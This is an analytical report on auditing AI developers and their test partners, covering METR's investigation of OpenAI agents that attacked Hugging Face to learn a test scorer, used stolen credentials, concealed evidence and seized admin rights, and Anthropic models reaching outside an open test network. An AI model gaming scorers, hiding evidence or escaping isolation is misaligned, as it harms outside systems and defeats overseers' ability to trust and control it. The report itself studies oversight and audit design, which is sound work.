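An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. The investigators could not query the internal model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore had only records of what the model had already done, and could not do experiments like Anthropic's on Mythos 5, which depended on running the model again.

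The investigators also could not read all the records, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise the transcripts. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators spot-checked where they could. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a draft chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. A third described an agent's use of stolen credentials without making it clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them, since the same model had taken part in the attack. Using another developer's model would have reduced this risk, but OpenAI would have had to let that model read its confidential transcripts.

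### Who controlled the investigation

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR could say whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and the two tried to agree on wording to describe each removal. METR's private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the report to 30, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also withheld some details of how it had trained and used the internal model. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

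CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes concern among researchers and evaluators that leading AI companies could influence reviews by restricting publication and controlling access to sensitive information. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports another objection, that the companies choose their own reviewers. These concerns apply to the work at OpenAI, where the company invited the investigators, set the dates, supplied the data and could edit what the public would read.

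METR's investigators acknowledge they knew that a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on a draft, but they stand by their conclusions on the seven questions. Refusing payment does not remove this pressure, because an organisation that depends on voluntary access still has a reason to stay on good terms with developers. The report's facts and figures are therefore more trustworthy than its tone.

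The investigators describe their access largely favourably. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, and they say that the broader data greatly strengthened the report. On the third visit they discovered that a term they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was the name of one agent. They also concluded from the agents' reasoning that the main purpose of the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Hugging Face could not have established this purpose from its own logs, which would record only what the agents did on its systems.

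The terms let METR reach its own conclusions but not choose the questions or, for the first two visits, the transcripts. For example, the report is informative about the agents' concealment of evidence, and often unflattering to OpenAI's models on that subject, but it provides no evidence about whether OpenAI's response was adequate.

### When readers cannot see the auditor's evidence

In 2025, Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. METR read the unredacted report and agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic also asked METR to judge the redactions. METR considered their scope, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether they balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's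 disagreements with the report. It found that the redactions were small and justified, and that the public version marked where each one occurred. Readers outside both organisations could not see the redacted text, but they knew where it was missing and had METR's opinion on whether it mattered.

Much of the other evidence consisted of statements from Anthropic. METR sent the company an assurance checklist of statements to confirm, like the one it had used with OpenAI. Anthropic indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The original answer may have been an honest mistake, but METR would not have discovered it by accepting the checklist as written.

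METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, so it could compare the two accounts. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing used in training. When it released the review, METR said its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game them. Such a developer could, for instance, withhold a document that METR had no reason to know existed.

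METR has been willing to criticize a company that gave it private access. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. METR's criticisms included a staff survey's small sample and framing. Anthropic had given METR a confidential supplement to the report, which METR says contained the survey questions and some results of internal monitoring.

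The redactions were much heavier in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and had access to data on training, computing and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them.

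Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, accepted in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would expose commercial secrets and give competitors a roadmap, which would worsen the risks METR is concerned about. The argument is plausible, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would be useful to a rival. But without seeing the redacted material, readers cannot tell whether the argument justifies each redaction.

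METR's report has a table listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kinds of material they are missing. They can also check part of the result against other published figures. In the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic had earlier reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. The difference therefore depends on data that only Anthropic and METR have seen.

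The redactions matter most where METR was unsure. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to continued progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times and had no confidence in this conclusion. The commentator thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these obstacles. Outside experts who might have resolved some of METR's doubts therefore cannot see what they were about.

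The argument for accepting such reviews anyway is that they can expose differences between a company's private and public statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Readers of only the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might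 already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

HeadTopics' *Why a new report on Anthropic automating AI development is alarming researchers* reports that Anthropic gave METR more information than the two had planned, but criticises how liberally the company used its right to redact. Because access and publication are separate decisions, METR's evidence could improve between 2025 and 2026 even as the share of it that readers could examine fell. Readers now have better reason to think that METR knows what is happening inside Anthropic, but less opportunity to catch METR's mistakes. A second auditor with the same access could look for those mistakes without publishing any secrets.

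### Records that are harder to alter or leave out

Better record-keeping by the companies would reduce some of these weaknesses. An append-only log accepts new entries but does not let anyone change or delete old ones. If the system also numbers every run when it starts, a missing transcript leaves a gap in the sequence that the auditor can ask about. This would make it harder for a developer to discard a batch of runs after seeing the scores. It would also have given Anthropic a full list of its cyber runs in July, regardless of which ones its staff believed could reach the internet.

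An append-only log can still contain false entries, and it omits any run started outside the usual system. Whoever administers the log may also be able to replace all of it. An auditor can detect a replacement if the company hands over a cryptographic commitment (a short fingerprint of the log) in advance, but the fingerprint does not show that the entries were true.

A separate party could also receive a copy of the log while the test is running. By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had obtained administrator rights on the system that stored the message board, which OpenAI copied the next day. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages to any important extent, but could not rule it out. If another organisation had held a copy beyond the agents' reach, METR could have compared the two versions.

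The value of a separate copy of the log depends on who keeps it. A separate team within the company protects the log from tampering by the model or a single dishonest employee, but not from tampering ordered by management. An evaluation partner is more independent, though it may rely on the developer for business, and its logs are weak evidence about its own mistakes. An auditor is a better keeper if the developer is willing to share sensitive transcripts outside the company. In every case, the developer's systems still produce the entries, so the keeper can show that nobody changed the log after receipt, but not that it was accurate when it arrived.

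Auditors can also compare two records of the same events, such as a network log and the transcripts. If the network log shows a connection that no transcript explains, a transcript may be missing or incomplete. If a transcript describes a download that does not appear in the network log, the transcript may be false, or the log may not cover that route. METR made a similar comparison when it traced messages from the board back to the transcripts.

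Comparing transcripts with network logs requires accurate times. OpenAI's transcripts had approximate start and end times for each run but none for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct those. They checked their method against exact times that OpenAI had retrieved for 20 actions. Recording the time of every action from the start would have made this unnecessary. Even with accurate times, encryption usually hides the content of a connection, and when many agents share one service, the network log may not show which agent was responsible. A company that controls both records and intends to deceive can also make them agree, although it has to falsify more material to do so.

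The auditor still needs some control over which records to read. An auditor with a full list of runs can draw a random sample, which works well for finding common faults. If a scoring error affects 5% of runs, 60 randomly chosen transcripts have about a 95% chance of including at least one affected run. Rare events are much harder to find this way. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs among 141,006. An auditor who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six runs, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance.

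To find rare events, the auditor has to search the whole set of transcripts automatically. The auditor can write the search rule independently of the company and test it by planting transcripts of known incidents in the set and counting how many the search finds.

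## How much confidence a partner's assurance can justify

Often the auditor has no records to search and must rely on the evaluation partner's statement that it checked the environment and found nothing wrong. How much this statement should reassure the auditor depends on how likely a flaw was beforehand, how good the check was, and whether anyone carried it out. The auditor can combine these factors using Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

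### What a clean report does to the odds

As an illustration with invented numbers, take 1,000 test environments, of which 100 (10%) have a serious flaw. A check finds 90% of flaws and raises no false alarms. It therefore catches 90 of the flawed environments and passes the other 10, along with all 900 sound ones. That makes 910 clean reports, of which 10 are wrong, so an auditor who receives a clean report should put the chance of a flaw at 10/910, or about 1.1%. In the notation of Bayes' rule, where "clean" means a clean report:

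P(flaw | clean) = P(clean | flaw) × P(flaw) ÷ P(clean) = (0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.011

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the partner skipped the check and reported a clean result anyway. Of the 100 flawed environments, 50 get a clean report without any check, and the check misses the flaw in 5 of the other 50. Now 55 of the 955 clean reports are wrong, so a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw only to about 5.8%. In the formula, P(clean | flaw) has risen from 0.1 to 0.55.

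A more thorough check does little to fix this. If the check found 99% of flaws instead of 90%, a clean report would lower the chance of a flaw to about 0.11% if the auditor knew the check had been done, but only to 5.3% if there was an even chance that it hadn't. Proof that someone did the check, such as time-stamped output from attempts to connect to the internet, therefore helps the auditor more than a better procedure would.

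The 90% figure needs evidence too. An auditor could plant ten known flaws and count how many the partner finds. If the partner found nine, the true detection rate could still be as low as about 55% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, a clean report would leave a 4.8% chance of a flaw.

A single rate also hides differences between kinds of flaw. A clean review of a network diagram does not change the chance that someone set up a machine differently from the diagram, which is how Irregular's chief executive explained the 2026 fault.

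### When two checks share a source

Suppose a second check, as good as the first, also finds no flaw. If the two checks are independent, the second catches 9 of the 10 flawed environments that the first missed. That leaves one flawed environment among the 901 that pass both checks, so the chance of a flaw falls to about 0.11%. But suppose the checks have a common-cause failure, in which both checkers rely on the same wrong configuration document. If that document caused the first check to miss the 10 flawed environments, the second check passes them too, and the chance stays at 1.1%.

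The table adds a more pessimistic case, in which 30% of environments have a flaw before anyone checks.

| Evidence the auditor has | Chance of a flaw, starting from 10% | Chance of a flaw, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| One clean check, certainly carried out | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| One clean report, with an even chance that nobody did the check | 5.8% | 19% |
| Two independent clean checks | 0.11% | 0.43% |
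| Two clean checks that read the same document | 1.1% | 4.1% |

Most real checks partly overlap. Suppose each check misses 10% of flawed environments, and half of those misses come from a document that all the checkers read. Two clean checks then lower a 10% chance that the environment is flawed to about 0.58%. More checkers reading the same document cannot lower it below 0.55%, because in 5% of flawed environments the document causes every check to miss the flaw. One connection attempt from the machine is then stronger evidence than another hundred reviews of the document.

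To judge whether two checks are independent, the auditor can list what would have to be false for each to miss the flaw. Reviewing the prompt and reviewing the network diagram both fail if the engineers are wrong about how they set up the network. Attempting to connect does not depend on the engineers' beliefs, but it does depend on a complete list of machines. Brundage and colleagues describe better separation in food safety, where dairy farmers, processing plants and government inspectors each test milk with their own methods and for their own reasons.

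The clients of a single evaluation partner have no such separation. If four developers' clean reports all relied on one partner's statement about a shared network, a regulator who treated them as independent checks would estimate the chance of a flaw at about 0.001%. The correct figure would still be 1.1%, roughly a thousand times higher. A client's report adds evidence only if the client ran its own test. A lack of complaints is also weak evidence, because a client that never looked for a flaw would be unlikely to report one.

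AI developers are likely to share testing partners because there are so few to choose from. Irregular, which has about 35 employees, is one of the few companies that specialise in advanced security tests of AI models, according to StartupCafe. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026), published on 11 August, highlighted that the three known cases involved the same supplier. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026), published the same day, named Google as another user of Irregular, more than five weeks before Google confirmed its own incidents. An auditor who kept a list of each partner's clients would have had good reason to question Google in August.

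### Sampling runs and sampling configurations

An auditor who doubts the partner's statement can read a random sample of the runs, but a sample of 1,000 would probably miss all six harmful ones among Anthropic's 141,006. The probability of missing any particular run is 1 − 1,000/141,006, or about 0.993, and the probability of missing all six is about 0.993⁶ ≈ 0.96, so the auditor has about a 4% chance of drawing at least one. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read a share f of the runs such that (1 − f)⁶ = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 0.39, or about 55,000 runs.

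This number assumes that the auditor recognises every harmful run they read. If they recognise nine out of ten, it rises to about 62,000. A 95% chance of drawing at least one of the six is also a modest goal, because four of them belonged to the same incident and the auditor could still miss the others. To have a 95% chance of drawing the single run in which Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package, the auditor would have to read 95% of all the runs, or about 134,000.

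Sampling configurations can work much better than sampling runs. A configuration is one combination of scenario, network rules and machine set-up, and a partner may use it for many runs. The open connection was part of the configuration. Anthropic confirmed in September that the four runs in the largest incident all repeated one evaluation. Once an auditor had tested that evaluation's network, reading more of its runs would not have helped establish whether the network was closed.

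Suppose the 141,006 runs came from 200 configurations, three of which had an open connection. An auditor who tested 126 configurations at random would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the three, and could probably test all 200. Because the test checks for the open connection itself, it would also expose a faulty configuration in which no model had yet attacked anyone. The clients' shared dependence on the partner makes their reports nearly worthless as confirmation, but it also makes the auditor's own test more valuable. If the partner builds many configurations from one template, a single test of the template may reveal a fault that affects every client.

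A configuration can change after the test. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes in settings that make an audit's findings out of date. They are writing about deployed AI products, but a test network can also drift if an engineer opens a port to install software and forgets to close it. The auditor should therefore test the live environment shortly before a batch of runs, and repeat the test at times the partner can't predict.

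Neither kind of sample covers a run that is missing from the list, such as the January 2026 run that Anthropic's first search missed. A 95% confidence level from a sampling calculation therefore applies only to the runs on the list. A list of configurations can be incomplete in the same way.

To check for missing runs, the auditor needs a second record kept for a different purpose, such as the developer's server logs of requests to the model or the cloud provider's bills to the partner. If a bill shows 40 machines running on a day with no listed tests, the auditor can ask what they were doing. Brundage and colleagues recommend a broader version of this called compute accounting, which tracks how a company uses its computing power to reveal undisclosed work. They warn that it is technically difficult and that auditors at the lower levels of assurance will probably have to take claims about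 computing on trust.

### Who pays, and what a false statement costs

A partner's incentives affect the chance that a flawed environment gets a clean report. In the earlier example, a partner that did every check but concealed half the flaws it found would give clean reports to 55% of flawed environments. A partner with an even chance of never doing the check would give clean reports to the same share, so in both cases a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw only to 5.8%. An auditor who receives only the report cannot distinguish the two partners.

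A partner that depends on a developer for its next contract, or for access to the next model, has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. AEF-1, a standard from a group of AI evaluation organisations, says that payment should not depend on the results. Brundage and colleagues consider this insufficient, because an evaluator may still expect its findings to affect future work or access. Other professions often consider a firm's independence threatened when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its annual fees. A testing company that earned its income equally from five AI developers would get 20% from each, which is above both limits. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of leading developers may make a higher limit necessary.

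The pressure on a partner also depends on what it is vouching for. A developer has good reason to want the truth about isolation, since a model's escape would bring it bad publicity, though the partner may fear losing the client if it admits a fault. When a model scores low on a dangerous capability, neither side gains much from looking for a fault that made the score too low. The partner's assurance may therefore deserve more weight when it concerns network isolation than when it concerns the score. An admission of fault deserves more weight than either assurance, because a partner has little reason to invent a fault in its own work.

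A partner that built the environment is also vouching for its own work. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar conflict at Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. Enron paid the firm $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing, and some of the audit covered work the firm had helped design. Their account of Boeing shows that the signer's own position matters too. Some Boeing employees certified aircraft on behalf of the US aviation regulator. In internal surveys, 39% perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. An engineer asked for an assurance two days before a release deadline may face similar pressure.

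Insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the industry could pay evaluators instead. Brundage and colleagues recommend research into these options but do not choose among them, because there is little evidence on how well they work. One exception they cite is an experiment by Duflo and colleagues, published in 2013, with pollution auditors in India. The auditors reported more truthfully when the factories no longer chose or paid them and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show that changing who pays would be enough.

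Penalties for false statements can also make a report more credible, but only if somebody is likely to discover the falsehood. Suppose skipping a check saves a partner $50,000 and has a 5% chance of being discovered. The penalty must then exceed $1 million ($50,000 ÷ 0.05) for the partner to expect to lose money by skipping the check. If occasional spot checks raised the chance of discovery to 25%, a penalty of just over $200,000 would be enough. Spot checks are also more practical than larger penalties when the partner is small, because it cannot pay a fine larger than its assets.

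A penalty for lying does not prevent honest mistakes. According to Anthropic, neither it nor Irregular knew that the connection was open, so each could have sincerely signed a statement that the network was closed. A penalty for failing to test the network would have been more useful. The wording of the statement matters for the same reason. Someone can sign "the environment is isolated" and be honestly mistaken, but someone who signs "we tried to reach three outside addresses from each of 14 machines this morning, and every attempt failed" knows whether it is true. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from accounting that audits improved when the lead auditor had to sign the findings.

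Severe penalties may lead a partner to conceal a fault it discovers later, or to refuse to give any statement. Brundage and colleagues expect that evaluators would turn down work on the riskiest systems if their liability were out of proportion to their fees. They propose limited legal protection for evaluators who follow good practice.

A refusal to allow inspection is also evidence of a flaw, though often weak evidence, and an auditor who leaves it out of the calculation treats it as neutral. If partners with a flaw refuse 60% of the time and partners without one refuse 30% of the time, a refusal raises the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 18%. The increase is modest because partners often have legitimate reasons to refuse. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification.

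### The AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit of an AI company can support. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and needs more direct evidence.

| Level | What the auditor still takes on trust | Main evidence required | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Most of what the company says | A few weeks or months of tests through an API, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Achievable now |
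| AAL-2, moderate | That the sampled areas are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Months of work, samples of test logs, repetition of some internal evaluations, interviews across departments | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Continuous monitoring over several years, full access to all models, authority to examine any system or decision | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
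| AAL-4, very high | That nobody has a wholly new method of evasion or an unknown way to break well-studied cryptography | Logs that reveal tampering, signed evidence from hardware, unannounced inspections, several teams with no shared dependencies | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of the most advanced AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could each cost several million dollars a year, and their dates for these two levels depended on large investments beginning soon. METR's work inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 resembles AAL-2 in length and access, although METR studied the pace of AI research, not test infrastructure.

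The levels mainly address whether the company did what it says it did. An AAL-1 auditor largely assumes it did. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the evaluations to check, and can catch carelessness or cherry-picked results. Auditors look seriously for deliberate deception only at AAL-3 and AAL-4.

### Whether the levels cover a partner's machines

The levels describe how much of the developer an auditor can see, but they are much less clear about companies the developer relies on. Brundage and colleagues discuss subcontractors only as specialists who work for the auditor. They name Irregular as one of the private evaluators in the young auditing profession, so their scheme treats it as a source of assurance, not as something to audit. Their list of access types, which they call non-exhaustive, includes the results, prompts, scoring rules and logs of outside evaluations, but not the network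 or machines on which an outside partner ran them.

In the case of the 2026 fault, an AAL-1 auditor would probably have accepted the developer's sincere but mistaken statement that the network was closed. An AAL-2 auditor might have repeated some of the evaluations, but any it repeated on Irregular's network would have had the same open connection. The people interviewed would have made the same honest mistake, and a small sample of logs would probably have missed the harmful runs.

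At AAL-3 the auditor has authority to examine any of the company's systems, but the developer cannot extend that authority to a partner's machines unless its contract with the partner allows it. Continuous monitoring would have given the auditor a better chance of detecting the problem, because the developer held transcripts of what its models did on the partner's network. Anthropic eventually found the incidents in such transcripts. An AAL-3 auditor could therefore have noticed the consequences of the fault without being able to inspect its cause.

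AAL-4 comes closest to a solution because it requires several teams with no shared dependencies. If that rule extended to evaluation partners, two teams that both relied on Irregular's network would not count as separate. AAL-4 also calls for short-notice inspections of physical facilities, but its description does not specify whether these include a partner's facilities.

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that an audit of a business that builds on an AI model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model. By the same logic, an audit that relies on a partner's tests is fully credible only if someone has audited the partner's test environment. The paper also requires each audit report to list what the auditor excluded and why, including any denial of access. An auditor who reaches AI Assurance Level 2 (AAL-2) for a developer but has only a partner's word about the test network could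 therefore report that level for the developer and list the partner's infrastructure as an exclusion.

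## How financial auditors and testing laboratories rely on work they cannot inspect

Suppose a company pays its employees through an outside payroll firm, whose software calculates wages and taxes and sends the totals straight into the company's accounts. The company's auditor must give an opinion on those accounts, but has no contract with the payroll firm and may never see its computers. This is common in financial auditing, and the profession has detailed rules for it. Even so, the Center for Audit Quality (2017), an American body that represents audit firms, warned that it can be hard to understand how a provider produces its information, because the provider's systems are outside the company under audit.

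Many countries follow the international standard ISA 402. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates audit in the United Kingdom, publishes a British edition with a few additions, *ISA (UK) 402* (2018). The American equivalent is *AS 2601*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress established to oversee the audits of public companies. Both standards are mainly about controls, which are procedures that prevent or catch errors, such as requiring a second person to approve every change to an employee's pay.

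### How much the client can check for itself

The auditor begins with the client, the company whose accounts are under audit. If the client authorises each transaction and the provider only processes it, the client can compare what it sent with what came back. For example, a company that knows its employees' hours and pay rates can recalculate a sample of wages. If the auditor tests these checks and finds that they work, the FRC standard allows the auditor to rely on them regardless of the provider's own controls. The auditor can then be confident in the payroll figures while knowing little about the payroll firm's computers.

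This is much harder when the provider initiates the transactions as well as processing them, because the client has few records of its own to compare them with. AI developers are often in this position when an evaluation partner writes the task, builds the network and produces the score. A developer that keeps transcripts of its model's actions can check the score against them, but they are weak evidence of how the partner set up its machines.

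ISA 402 also limits how far an auditor can rely on the provider's statements. A letter from the provider may be reliable evidence if it agrees with records the client keeps itself. Without such records, the letter only repeats what the provider's records show and is not reliable evidence on its own. In the standard's example, a client uses both an investment manager and a custodian, a firm that holds the assets. Each keeps independent records, so the auditor can compare the two. Under the same rule, a partner's letter stating that a test network was closed would not be reliable evidence on its own if the developer had no record of its own about the network.

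The British edition notes that a provider's promise to compensate the client has no direct bearing on whether the figures are right, although compensation may help the client survive a failure. It adds that a provider with little money relative to its workload may come under pressure that leads to errors or deliberate misstatements.

### Type 1 and type 2 reports

When the client's own records are not enough, the auditor can ask for a report from an auditor hired by the provider. In the United States this is usually called a SOC 1 (System and Organization Controls) report. The provider's management describes its system, its controls and their objectives, such as ensuring that only authorised staff can change a pay rate. The provider's auditor then gives an opinion on the description and on whether the controls could achieve those objectives.

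A type 1 report stops there and applies to a single date. For a type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, and describes the tests and their results.

| | Type 1 report | Type 2 report |
|---|---|---|
| Time covered | One date | A stated period, such as January to June |
| Work by the provider's auditor | Interviews, documents and observation | The same, plus tests of whether the controls worked |
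| Test results in the report | None | Each test, its result and any relevant exceptions |
| What it might show about a closed AI test network | The firewall rules were suitable and in place on 30 June | Attempts to connect to the internet failed on every sampled day from January to June |

A type 1 report can still expose a false description. In an example in AS 2601, a provider writes that staff need passwords to enter its system, but its auditor finds that two of the four applications don't require them. But the report cannot show that the controls work from day to day, so the client's auditor may not use it to justify lowering the estimated risk that controls will fail to catch an error.

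The PCAOB's *AI 18* (AI stands for "auditing interpretation") requires the provider's auditor to disclose in a type 2 report any exception that could matter to the clients' auditors, even if the control met its objective overall. If the auditor sampled 40 pay changes and found two without approval, the report must give both numbers and explain what went wrong. Irregular's claim of fewer than one incident in 10,000 advanced simulations would fall well short of this standard, because the company has not said how it searched for incidents.

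A report also becomes less useful over time. If the tests cover January to June and the client's financial year ends in December, the client's auditor needs other evidence about the second half, especially if the provider has changed its software or staff. If the test period falls entirely outside the client's year, the FRC standard does not allow the auditor to rely on the tests without further work. The problem would be worse for AI evaluations. A payroll system runs much the same way every month, but an evaluation partner may set up a new network for each model and have only two or three days to deliver the results. A type 2 report would therefore be more useful if it tested the procedure for setting up and checking each network rather than a single network.

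The provider normally chooses which type of report to commission and which control objectives it covers. Its auditor must be satisfied that those objectives are reasonable, but gives no opinion on any others. An evaluation partner could truthfully present a clean report that covers who may log in to its machines but not whether those machines can reach the internet. The client's auditor therefore has to check whether the listed objectives cover the facts that the accounts, or the score, depend on.

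The client's auditor must also look into the competence of the provider's auditor and their independence from the provider. If the report seems insufficient, the client's auditor can ask to see the working papers or discuss the tests. These reports are not public, and the sample wording in AS 2601 restricts them to the provider's management, its customers and the customers' auditors. An evaluation partner could use the same arrangement to share details of its network with a developer's auditor without revealing them to its competitors or hackers.

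The client's auditor remains fully responsible for the opinion on the accounts, whatever the report contains. Both standards bar the auditor from citing the provider's auditor as a partial basis for a clean opinion, although British law may sometimes require a mention. This encourages the client's auditor to read the report closely before accepting it, because they cannot shift the blame for a wrong opinion to the provider's auditor.

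### Subcontractors that the report leaves out

A provider may depend on a subcontractor. The payroll firm, for example, might rent its computers from a data centre. The provider can then choose between two kinds of report. In an inclusive report, the provider's auditor also examines the relevant controls at the subcontractor. In a carve-out report, the auditor excludes those controls and says so.

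The carve-out can be very large. AI 18 includes a sample report on an imaginary trust company that uses an outside firm "for all of its computerized application processing". The report states that the examination did not extend to that firm's controls. A reader who saw only the clean opinion would not realise that the controls at the firm doing all this processing had been left out.

If the subcontractor's work matters to the accounts, the client's auditor has to seek evidence about the subcontractor by the same methods. This can be difficult because the client may have no contract with the subcontractor. Even the provider's auditor may struggle to produce an inclusive report, because the subcontractor usually isn't paying for it and may not cooperate.

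The provider must disclose that it uses a subcontractor for significant work and describe what the subcontractor does. If it doesn't, its auditor may have to give a qualified or adverse opinion on the description. But the provider does not ordinarily have to name the subcontractor. Two payroll firms could therefore depend on the same data centre without their clients' auditors knowing. For an auditor concerned about common-cause failures, the name may be the most important fact missing from the report. In the 2026 incidents, for example, the link between the developers' tests was that they used the same partner.

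### Duties that each side leaves to the other

Providers also design their services assuming that clients will do certain things. A payroll firm, for example, may pay everyone on the list it receives, assuming the client has removed people who have left. ISA 402 calls these duties complementary user entity controls. The provider must identify them in its description if the control objectives depend on them, and the provider's auditor must word the opinion so that it holds only if clients carry them out. The client's auditor must then find out whether the client has these controls in place and, when relying on a type 2 report, test whether they work.

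Suppose a company uses an outside payroll firm, and nobody has written down who removes former employees from the payroll. The company sends the same list every month and believes the payroll firm checks it against the tax records, while the payroll firm believes the company has already checked it. The payroll firm's auditor finds that the firm pays exactly the people listed, and the company's auditor finds that the company sends the list on time. Both sets of controls work as designed, but the company keeps paying people who have left.

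A type 2 report would probably not expose this. AS 2601 requires the provider's auditor to make sure the description includes the client's duties only if the auditor is aware that they are needed, and that auditor does no testing at the clients. The auditor must also consider design faults that could cause errors and that clients would not generally be expected to catch. But an auditor who assumes that clients check their own lists would not count the missing check as a fault of the provider.

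The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular may have been a gap of this kind. Written lists of duties would help only if each duty had a name beside it and someone compared the two companies' lists. A partner's report can usefully include the sentence "The customer is responsible for verifying that the network is closed" if the customer's auditor then asks to see the test results.

### When the auditor cannot get the evidence

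If there is no report, or the report is inadequate, the auditor can ask the provider for information through the client, visit the provider and test its controls, or have another auditor do so. The auditor can also recalculate a sample of the provider's work or compare its output with the original documents. The payroll client, for instance, might still have signed contracts and bank statements, and the auditor could check the wages in the contracts against the payments in the bank statements.

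If none of this produces enough evidence, the auditor cannot give a clean opinion. The FRC standard describes three situations in which this happens: the auditor does not understand the provider's services well enough to judge the risks, relies on the provider's controls without enough evidence that they work, or needs records that exist only at the provider and cannot get access to them. Each is a limitation on the scope of the audit, whether or not anyone is at fault.

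The auditor then issues either a qualified opinion, which accepts the accounts except for a particular matter, or a disclaimer, which gives no opinion at all. The choice depends on how much of the accounts the possible errors could affect. If the payroll firm handles only a few seasonal workers, but their wages are large enough to matter to a reader, the auditor would probably qualify the opinion. If one provider keeps all of the company's books and refuses access, a disclaimer is more likely, because any figure in the accounts could be wrong. An adverse opinion, by contrast, requires evidence that the accounts are misstated.

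These rules stop auditors from treating missing evidence as favourable. An auditor of AI evaluations could apply the same reasoning. If only the cyber tests ran on an uninspected network, the auditor could exclude the cyber scores and accept the other results. If all the dangerous-capability tests ran there and the company's safety case depended on them, the auditor would have little basis for any opinion on that case.

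### The inspectors who could not enter China

Audit firms can also escape inspection. The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, reads the working papers of firms that audit US-listed companies to check whether they had enough evidence for their opinions. It does this in more than 50 jurisdictions, but the authorities in mainland China and Hong Kong had always obstructed it, according to the PCAOB (2022). IFLR's *PCAOB audit requirements for US-listed Chinese companies* describes a long-standing Chinese requirement that Chinese agencies mainly conduct on-site inspections themselves, or that foreign regulators rely on their results. American investors therefore had opinions from auditors whose work the PCAOB could not examine.

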